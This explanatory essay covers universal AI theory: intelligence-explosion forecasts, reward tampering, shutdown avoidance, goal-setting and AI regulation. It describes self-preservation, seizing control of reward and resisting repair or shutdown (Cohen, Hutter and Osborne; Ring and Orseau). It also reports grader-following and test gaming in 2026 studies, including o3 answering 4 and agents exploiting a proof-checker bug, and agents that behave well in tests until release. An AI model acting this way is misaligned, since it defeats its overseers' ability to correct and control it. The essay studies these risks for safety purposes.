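The definition of the score refers only to programs and rewards, so the human level isn't a special point on the scale. That doesn't prove that much higher scores are possible. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compares tic-tac-toe with chess. An adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can compute it, and programs now play far better than the best people while still falling short of perfect play. Hutter doubted that people are close to perfect play in the real world,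 but couldn't rule it out.

A better argument is that a program's owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, run it on faster chips and pool the experience of all the copies. Even if no single AI ever became cleverer than a person, a company could run millions of them at high speed. Genewein and colleagues think such a group might amount to an ASI, though nobody knows which tasks a large group of similar agents does better than one agent.

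### The limits that remain

Physics sets the outermost limits. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, which is far beyond any present computer. Even at that rate, the 100-bit version of AIXItl described earlier would need more than a century to choose one action if each step erased one bit.

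Other limits apply no matter how fast the computer is. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, unless someone can simulate the patients accurately enough. Factories take time to build. Measurements are never exact, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Even an ideal learner needs data, as the bound on the errors of Solomonoff induction shows.

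An ASI would face the same limits of complexity and logic as every other program, so it couldn't play provably perfect chess, for example. But current chess programs play very well without being perfect. Genewein and colleagues therefore think one can infer little from these limits about whether an ASI could do something like cure ageing. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation that needs little compute can be may be to find it and run it.

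### Why the upper limit has no dates

The theory gives no date for advances in AI, because it has no formula for how much intelligence a given amount of computing power produces. It does show that brute-force search gains very little from more computing power. If computing power grew tenfold every year, Levin search, whose running time doubles with each extra bit of program length, would reach programs about 3.3 bits longer each year. After a decade it would have gained 33 bits, or about four characters of Python.

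Practical systems do better because they search selectively. A chess program uses heuristics or learned judgement to choose the tiny share of possible games it examines. The amount of computation such shortcuts save varies by task, and researchers have to measure it by experiment.

Comparisons with the brain don't show how much capability a given amount of computing power yields either. Hutter cites estimates that a brain does 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10^15 at low precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. By these estimates, the data centre has the computing power of at least 150,000 brains, but that doesn't mean it could do the work of 150,000 scientists.

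The shape of the progress curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence is *t* at time *t* and reaches the maximum of 1 at time 1. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *t*) instead, the same program becomes infinitely intelligent at time 1, although it plays the same. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Whether this means steady or accelerating progress depends on how much capability each point represents.

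### Tenfold a year?

Forecasters often start from effective compute, which grows through better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would increase effective compute ten billion-fold.

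Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 also include a growth rate of 2.5, but this one is the yearly growth in the computing power of the chips sold, so it already includes improvements in the chips.

| Yearly growth | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 1.49× |
| Spending on chips | 2.5× | about 1.7× (implied) |
| Computing power of new chips | 3.75× (implied) | 2.5× |
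| Effective compute, if algorithms improve 3× | 11.25× | 7.5× |

Growth of 7.5-fold a year compounds to about 560 million-fold over ten years, much less than ten billion-fold. But the computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, partly because developers train for longer and use more chips at once. With the same 3-fold gain from algorithms, effective compute for those training runs would grow 15-fold a year.

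The gain from algorithms is the least certain factor. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates it at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

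Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured algorithmic gains may result from growing computing power, because some improvements help more at larger scale. If so, a slowdown in chip purchases would also slow algorithmic progress, and the total would fall by more than the table suggests.

Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper even if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least 4-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen even faster, by 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition between suppliers.

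### The argument for an intelligence explosion

These estimates assume steady growth rates. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen if AI systems did the research that makes computers cheaper. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

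dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, money and cheap computing add researchers, and in the second, more researchers make computing costs fall faster. Solomonoff chose A so that costs would halve every four years if *c* stayed at 1. For any positive R, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. It does so in about 11 years if a year's spending would buy a tenth of a community at the starting price. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold by then.

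Hutter repeats a simpler version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

The table shows why the growth rate matters. In the second column, a quantity grows at a constant 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. In the third, the rate starts at 10 per cent but rises in proportion to the level, so it reaches 20 per cent when the quantity has doubled. In the last column, the rate falls as the level rises.

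| Year | Constant rate | Rate rises with the level | Rate falls with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite | 2 |

For the first few years the columns look much alike, so early data can't easily show which kind of growth is under way.

AI could become much faster without becoming much more intelligent. Hutter points out that if a simulated world and its inhabitants all ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice only that the world outside had slowed down. If only the agent runs faster, it can think longer about each observation but gets no more observations. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a faster-thinking dog still won't beat a decent human at chess. The Legg–Hutter score also has a finite maximum,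 which is AIXI's score, so an intelligence explosion in this theory could only be a very fast rise towards that limit.

### Does research get harder faster than AI gets better?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, because research usually has diminishing returns. The three growth columns show how the outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to the level of AI. If progress gets no harder, the growth rate rises with the level, and the level explodes. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to the level, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 10 per cent. If the difficulty rises with the square of the level, growth slows and becomes linear.

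There is good evidence that difficulty does rise. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they argue that this increase took decades, whereas effective compute that grows tenfold a year could supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year.

That reply is strong for the thinking part of research but weaker for the rest. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only twice as fast. AI research faces this limit because it needs large training runs and new chips. It also needs reliable tests. In one simulated mathematics conference, AI agents discovered a bug in the proof checker that let them swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group.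 A self-improving system that learns from such a test would get better at passing it but not at mathematics.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that AI is a "normal technology" which changes society only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it. This is plausible for hospitals and courts, but less so for AI laboratories, which can use their own systems immediately. Some researchers outside these laboratories have also adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Slow adoption could still delay an explosion indirectly, by reducing the income that pays for more chips.

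AI researchers were divided over the explosion argument before the current models appeared. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave it a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, about the same as in 2016.

### The founders' forecasts in December 2026

In 1985 Solomonoff thought that a general theory of problem solving would most likely take 2 to 25 years to develop, and that machines with near-human ability in fields such as mathematics might follow about a decade later, which would have been by the early 2020s. Such machines arrived around then, but mostly without a general theory.

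Solomonoff also predicted that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a brain, would cost $100 million in 2025. Ten thousand H100s cost a few hundred million dollars, so the prediction was close if a brain does 10^15 operations a second. Two large errors cancelled out. Solomonoff's starting guess of $10 million per brain was far too low, but chips improved about 11 million-fold in forty years, at 1.5-fold a year, instead of the expected thousandfold.

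Solomonoff's equations become infinite in about 2036 if spending is $10 million a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, they would become infinite within months. But the equations apply only once machines can do the research as well as people, and cheap hardware doesn't guarantee that.

Hutter's 2012 predictions are harder to test. He thought this century might see a technological explosion, which would certainly increase speed but not necessarily intelligence.

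Legg's forecast is the most precise. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* reports that in 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and that he repeated the figure in 2023. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a later version of the forecast, which applies to AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI, which could also produce exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

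A single 50 per cent forecast can't turn out wrong, and its log loss is one bit whatever happens. But Legg chose the date 15 years before people began to argue seriously about whether AGI had arrived, which is impressive. The order of events has been nearly the reverse of what he expected, since AI has managed some exceptional achievements before it can reliably do an ordinary job. By December 2026 it had produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, as well as the Navier–Stokes result. Yet when Epoch AI tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee. Epoch's staff do specialised research, so that standard may be higher than minimal AGI requires.

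## Would an ideal reward maximiser do what its makers want?

AIXI's equation takes reward as an input and doesn't specify what earns it. The same agent would sort parcels or spread false rumours, whichever brought more reward. Its makers can therefore combine any goal they can express as reward with the highest level of ability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this point: almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. AIXI is a counterexample, at least in theory, because it could predict every step of a moral argument, but the argument would change its actions only if it changed the reward AIXI expected. A more serious objection is that the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. Developers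 usually shape a system's abilities and goals in the same training, so some combinations may be far more common than others.

### Would it resist being switched off?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying in operation and controlling resources. A reward maximiser, for example, collects no more reward once it is switched off. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests that, whatever rewards its creators gave it, AIXI would arguably seek power even if this harmed them.

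In one formal exception, subtracting a constant from every reward can make an AIXI-style agent prefer to risk death, as the earlier example with a safe and a dangerous action showed. This assumes that the agent's missing probability stands for its chance of dying. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more general result for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is below zero, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available, because death has a value of 0.

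So instrumental convergence doesn't hold for every reward maximiser. But negative rewards are not much use as a safety measure, because an agent that shuts itself down at the first opportunity does no work and might harm people who tried to keep it running.

Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Each step it survives doubles the odds of a hypothesis with no risk of death relative to one with a 50% risk at each step, so ten steps multiply those odds by 1,024. If it goes on surviving, its estimate of the risk on its present course goes to zero, whatever the true risk is, though it may still be sure that some other action would kill it.

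### Agents that can alter their inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that runs any program the agent sends it. They compared four AIXI-style agents that differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
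| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon observing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Makes its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reward-seeker starts using the box no later than when it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects otherwise. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. The goal-seeker may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the goal takes ten steps in the world and three with the box, a probability above 1/128 is enough. The knowledge-seeker has little use for the box, because it only returns what the agent told it to produce.

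Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeker with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. In a simplified case where the agent already knows its environment, its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. This holds whatever its original task was. Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems.

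Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its inputs. The agent then gains nothing from a false input, because the input doesn't improve the world in its model. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die while drying their hair. I think the harder problem is specifying which parts of a learned model represent the things people care about.

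### Would an agent look for a way to control its reward?

Ring and Orseau gave their agents the box, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its reward without such help.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and a supervisor types in a score that a computer sends to the robot as its reward. One hypothesis is that reward measures how well the robot has sorted the parcels. Another is that reward is the number the computer sends. As long as nobody interferes with the computer, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. The argument assumes that an advanced agent will think of both hypotheses, since it should be at least as good as people at generating them. It also assumes that the agent's prior doesn't make the second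 hypothesis negligible.

The next premise is that the agent will test the difference if the test is cheap enough. Suppose sorting earns 0.6 per step, and the robot can instead spend one step overwriting the score with a 1. If the intended hypothesis is true, it earns nothing on that step and goes back to sorting. If the other is true, it earns 1 on that step and every later one. When the unintended hypothesis has probability p, the test pays if the robot has more than

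1.5 × (1 − p)/p

steps left. For p = 0.1, that means 14 steps or more. If the overwriting works, the robot does receive a 1, which supports the unintended hypothesis. As Cohen and colleagues put it, no observation can refute the idea that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself.

Once the robot controls the number, it can increase its expected reward only by making that control more secure. Its makers might repair the computer or cut the power, so it has a reason to stop them. More energy and equipment could always make a failure slightly less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes how such an agent could outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. This part of the argument assumes that some way of taking control exists and that the agent can defeat people who try to stop it.

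Taking over also has to be safer for the agent than the alternatives. Ring and Orseau mention that an agent might protect itself by hiding or negotiating, as well as by eliminating threats. An agent that would probably lose a conflict has a good reason to avoid one.

### Which premises do critics reject?

The most influential objection is that trained systems don't try to maximise reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting away trash, training strengthens its habits of recognising and picking up trash. If the robot later learns that pressing a button also produces reward, it may still leave the button alone because it foresees that pressing it would turn the robot into a system that no longer puts away trash.

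Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward maximisers. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but people don't generally try to spread their genes as widely as possible. If the goal in training is always the only red object, selecting for high reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward and would kill its makers to secure it, but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replies that in systems like AlphaGo, the search through possible moves does maximise reward directly. That is correct, but AlphaGo's search uses a fixed rule for who has won, so it doesn't have to learn where its reward comes from and has no unintended hypothesis to test.

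*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that people can easily see how tampering would increase reward, so an advanced system could presumably see it too. This supports the premise that an agent would think of the unintended hypothesis, but it doesn't answer Turner's objection, which is about what the agent would want. A better reply is that an agent that must succeed at many unfamiliar tasks, with reward as its only guide, has to learn what produces reward and act on what it learns. The objection therefore seems strongest for systems that repeat familiar behaviour, and weaker for systems that plan and keep learning from reward while in use.

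The premise about the prior can also fail. An agent that has seen only chess positions needs a much longer program to describe a computer that sends scores than to describe the rules of chess. If the difference is 20 bits, p is about one in a million, and the test in the parcel example is worthwhile only if more than about 1.5 million steps remain. An agent that already models offices, computers and people needs few extra bits, so the prior offers the least protection with the agents that would be most useful.

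### What each remedy gives up

A simple remedy is to shorten the robot's planning horizon. With p = 0.1, a robot that plans only ten steps ahead won't test its reward signal, but it also can't carry out long projects.

Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose the designers of a delivery vehicle wrote its reward for an area without ice. A literal maximiser might drive across ice because the reward contains no penalty for it. The uncertain agent reasons that the designers could have written the same reward even if they considered ice very dangerous, so it goes round. The detour loses some time when the ice is harmless, and the method requires a good model of how designers choose rewards. If the agent keeps learning its goal from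 messages that it can influence, the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe also remains.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an AIXI-style agent that is pessimistic about anything new. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from an untried scheme but could lose a great deal. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted AI. If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving −L from then on is enough to make it hand over control.

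They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it, and each extra bit in that program doubles the L that the proof requires. The agent also lets mentors take over at random times so that it can learn from them, and it eventually does about as well as the best of them, or better, at almost all steps. But this may take a long time. With γ = 0.95 and the schedule in their theorem, these random periods would still take up about a third of the agent's time after a million steps, and about 6.5 per cent after a billion.

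The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result beyond its mentors. The mentors must also be safe. The agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor could be unable to prevent this. The agent is also incomputable, but Suwandi shows how to set an approximate version's threshold so cautiously that it never misses a handover the ideal agent would make. However, even an approximation that hands over at exactly the right moments can cause an event that the ideal agent would avoid.

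Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI, because it is the only one of the four agents they consider that behaves as designed. But nobody could direct it to a chosen task, such as sorting parcels, and it would value a harmful experiment as much as a harmless one that taught it the same amount.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed giving up goals and action. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, and could also block another system's action if the estimated risk of harm was too high. Unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, it would not act on the world to make its predictions come true. But people also want AI to do things. Someone who repeatedly asks such a system which plan has the best predicted result, and then carries out that plan, has built a planner. As Suwandi's earlier example showed,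 a planner tends to pick the plans that its predictor is wrong about.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a language model follows its grader, the program or model that scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one coding style and an opposing authority, such as OpenAI's leaders, preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes graders prefer, its behaviour depends on that belief.

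The later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the difference between the copies stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. In a separate example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

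Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone doesn't show that the model tried to please the grader.

These findings support one part of the idealised argument, that training can produce a system that follows the source of its reward when that conflicts with what its users or makers want. But the o3 experiment doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another reason, such as to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that motives close to reward-seeking carry different risks. Gaming a test may not require such a motive. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains that an agent can exploit a gap in its instructions or its test environment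 without deceiving anyone or intending to evade evaluation.

Language models also differ from AIXI in that they usually receive no reward while people are using them, so they have no stream of future reward to protect. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that constant reward-seeking poorly explains how the models behave in everyday use. Answering 4 to please a grader is very different from taking control of the grader. Turner's essay suggests a more direct test of whether a system reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

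## Who should set the goals of such a system, and could it matter morally itself?

Even if a system faithfully pursued whatever goal it received, someone would still have to choose that goal. AIXI's equation doesn't show which goal to choose or whether anything is good or bad for AIXI itself.

### Whose preferences become the reward?

Suppose Ana and Ben share a plot of land and an AI agent that can build one thing on it. Each gives their favourite option utility 1 and their least favourite 0. As in the earlier example with the apple, banana and chocolate, their break-even points give the utility of a workshop, which is 0.2 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben.

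| | Garden | Gym | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers tripled | 1 | 3 | 2.9 |

The workshop wins on the original scales, the garden wins if we halve Ben's numbers, and the gym wins if we triple them. Ben would make the same choices in all three cases, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave each person's unit of utility arbitrary. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 and making each person's utilities add up to 1 both seem fair, but the garden wins under the second method. Ana also has a reason to lie. If she claims that the workshop is worthless to her, the garden and the gym tie for the highest total at 1, and a coin toss between them gives her 0.5 on average instead of 0.2.

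The best argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms as each member's, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that a sum ignores fairness. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin has the same expected sum as giving the dose to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is better, but a group that strictly prefers it violates the independence axiom.

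People who disagree about outcomes may still agree on a procedure. One such procedure is the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the group picks the option with the highest product of gains over what each person would get without an agreement. If Ana and Ben would each get 0 without one, the product is 0.18 for the workshop and 0 for the other two options, so they pick the workshop. Tripling Ben's numbers doesn't change this result. But the procedure favours people with good alternatives. If Ben could build a private gym worth 0.95 to him, for example, he would refuse the workshop.

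Voting doesn't need a common scale either, but it may not produce a goal that an agent can maximise. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no utility function can express.

Developers could also avoid a single goal by giving each person their own agent. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says that AI should help people pursue their own goals and that power should be widely spread. But people's goals conflict, and OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* accepts that the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of others, so someone has to set limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier essay in which OpenAI's leaders wanted the limits and goals of such systems to be decided democratically, with users having a lot of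 control within those limits. For now, the companies that train the systems make most of these choices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he worries about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

### Could the system have interests of its own?

The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that people outside the room think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a system can seem intelligent without understanding anything. Legg replies that understanding, like consciousness, matters for measuring intelligence only if it affects performance. He adds that this doesn't rule out the existence of consciousness.

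An agent's Legg–Hutter score is its value averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. The score depends only on the agent's policy, so a conscious being and an enormous look-up table with the same policy would get the same score. If experience depends on how a system works inside, the score can't show whether a system has it. A low score doesn't rule out experience either, since a newborn baby would do badly in nearly every environment but can feel pain.

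A high score on a real machine might still be indirect evidence that the machine is conscious. Functionalists think the right kind of information processing produces consciousness, whatever hardware it runs on. If a machine with limited computing power could score highly only by using that kind of processing, a high score would make consciousness more likely. But according to integrated information theory, a rival account, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, and ordinary digital computers have almost none of the required structure, whatever program they run.

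Reward isn't a measure of pleasure. Adding the same constant to every reward can turn negative rewards positive without changing an agent's choices, so we can't tell from its behaviour which rewards, if any, feel bad.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. The most widely held view is that moral status comes from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, a mouse would have moral status but a superintelligence that felt nothing would not.

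Others think we owe respect to any being with agency, meaning one that sets and pursues its own goals, even if it has no feelings. AIXI is a superb planner but can't choose its final goal. Legg, answering a similar objection about intelligence, suggests that people may not choose their final goals either. For example, someone who decides to become a teacher may be following a biological drive to care for children. He notes that this idea is controversial and doesn't defend it.

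On another view, moral status depends on having interests, and an unfulfilled desire is a harm even if nobody feels it. Losing reward might then harm a reward maximiser. Defenders of this view need to explain why a thermostat doesn't have an interest in keeping a room at 20 °C.

If AI systems can suffer and people ignore it, the harm could be vast. If they can't, protecting them would take resources from beings who can suffer, and might make a dangerous system harder to switch off. Both mistakes would be more serious if there were many copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if current trends last ten years, the number of AI instances that can run could grow by a factor larger than the human population. If the goal were set by adding up preferences, with every copy counted equally, whoever ran the most copies would decide it.

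### Does a higher score mean greater worth?

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. Others soon used such tests to rank whole peoples. During the First World War, the US Army tested recruits who couldn't read English partly by having them add the missing horn to a drawing of a phonograph, an early record player. The psychologist Carl Brigham took recent immigrants' low scores as evidence of inborn inferiority and withdrew that conclusion only in 1930. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded" partly because of an intelligence test. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

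Legg's account of testing would have ruled out Brigham's inference. A blind person needs a spoken test, and a bored child may need a reward. On his account, calling an agent unintelligent means claiming that it would do badly in every reasonable test. A recruit's failure to recognise a phonograph doesn't show that.

There is a good case for a measure of intelligence that isn't based on human abilities, because a test built around them would miss a machine that solved problems in unfamiliar ways. Legg compares people who reserve the word "intelligence" for humans with the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air but denied that they flew. The Legg–Hutter score avoids favouring one culture or species, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, and that choice introduces a bias. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested letting agents keep their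 memories from one test environment to the next, so that intelligent ones could adapt to this bias.

No measure of ability shows how much a being is worth morally. If moral worth rose with the Legg–Hutter score, AIXI would be worth more than any person, and someone with advanced dementia would be worth very little. Changing the reference machine could also reverse the ranking of two people, as it did for agents A and B in the earlier example.

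The strongest opposing argument is that abilities seem to matter when we compare species. Most people think it worse to kill a person than a mouse, partly because death destroys the person's long-term plans and relationships. But those plans and relationships are interests, and a high-scoring agent may have no interests. Even if full moral status requires certain abilities, greater ability need not bring higher status. The philosopher John Rawls compared the basis of equality to being inside a circle, where points near the centre are no more inside than points near the edge.

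### Is it responsible to develop the theory?

Legg defended working on the subject in 2008, when most academics avoided it. He argued that truly intelligent machines would have such an enormous impact that even a small chance of building them soon was reason to prepare. Ethical debate is slow, as the centuries of argument over racial and gender equality show. If researchers waited until such machines seemed very likely, it would be too late to think the ethical problems through. This is a good argument for studying the consequences, but it doesn't by itself justify building the machines.

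The published theory gave safety researchers something exact to work on, and the results about delusion boxes and cautious agents depend on it. But developers can also use a definition of intelligence as a target when they build AI systems. Legg proposed using the Legg–Hutter score to guide artificial evolution, in which a computer produces many agents and keeps the best. The computer would test them first on trivial problems and then add harder ones. He didn't know how well this would work.

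Publishing the theory has probably done little harm so far, because developers built today's strongest systems mostly without it. For the same reason, proofs about AIXI may do little to make those systems safe. Both could change if someone used the theory to explain how trained networks generalise, since that knowledge would help people who want to make AI safer as well as people who only want to make it more powerful.

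### A ban on building capable planners

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an advanced agent would try to take control of its reward. Cohen later built on this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), written with Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. The paper proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

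In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time. An agent that maximises reward over a long horizon is the main example. The ban would apply before anyone built the system, because Cohen thinks safety tests can't work on these agents. A test that gave an agent a real chance to escape might let it succeed. A test with a fake chance would fail once an agent recognised it and behaved well until its release, even if such tests had worked on weaker agents for years.

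Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since a better imitation of a person is still only as capable as a person. Few leading models would now be exempt, because developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks. Another of Cohen's designs might be exempt from the ban because it doesn't plan far ahead. It works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens, an arrangement that would be inconvenient for most businesses.

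Cohen concedes that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and that some long-term planners might be "magnificent". But nobody knows how to build those reliably, so Cohen would relax the rules only when the science improves. Critics who doubt that training produces reward maximisers will think the ban gives up too much. Supporters can reply that the ban is justified as long as the danger is plausible and tests cannot rule it out.

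Deciding which systems are "sufficiently capable" is harder. Cohen suggests listing dangerous abilities and estimating how much computing power it takes to train a system with them. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) objects that agents get much of their planning ability from computation after training, and that they can store results, share them and keep learning. A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^23 in three years.

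Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human approval. If experience shows that every sequence of 99 actions carries very little risk, regulators could allow 100. A count of actions is easier to check than an agent's intentions, but the proposal assumes that single actions are harmless, and one action can start a long program. Osogami also mentions agents that behave well until a chosen date, so a safe record could be misleading.

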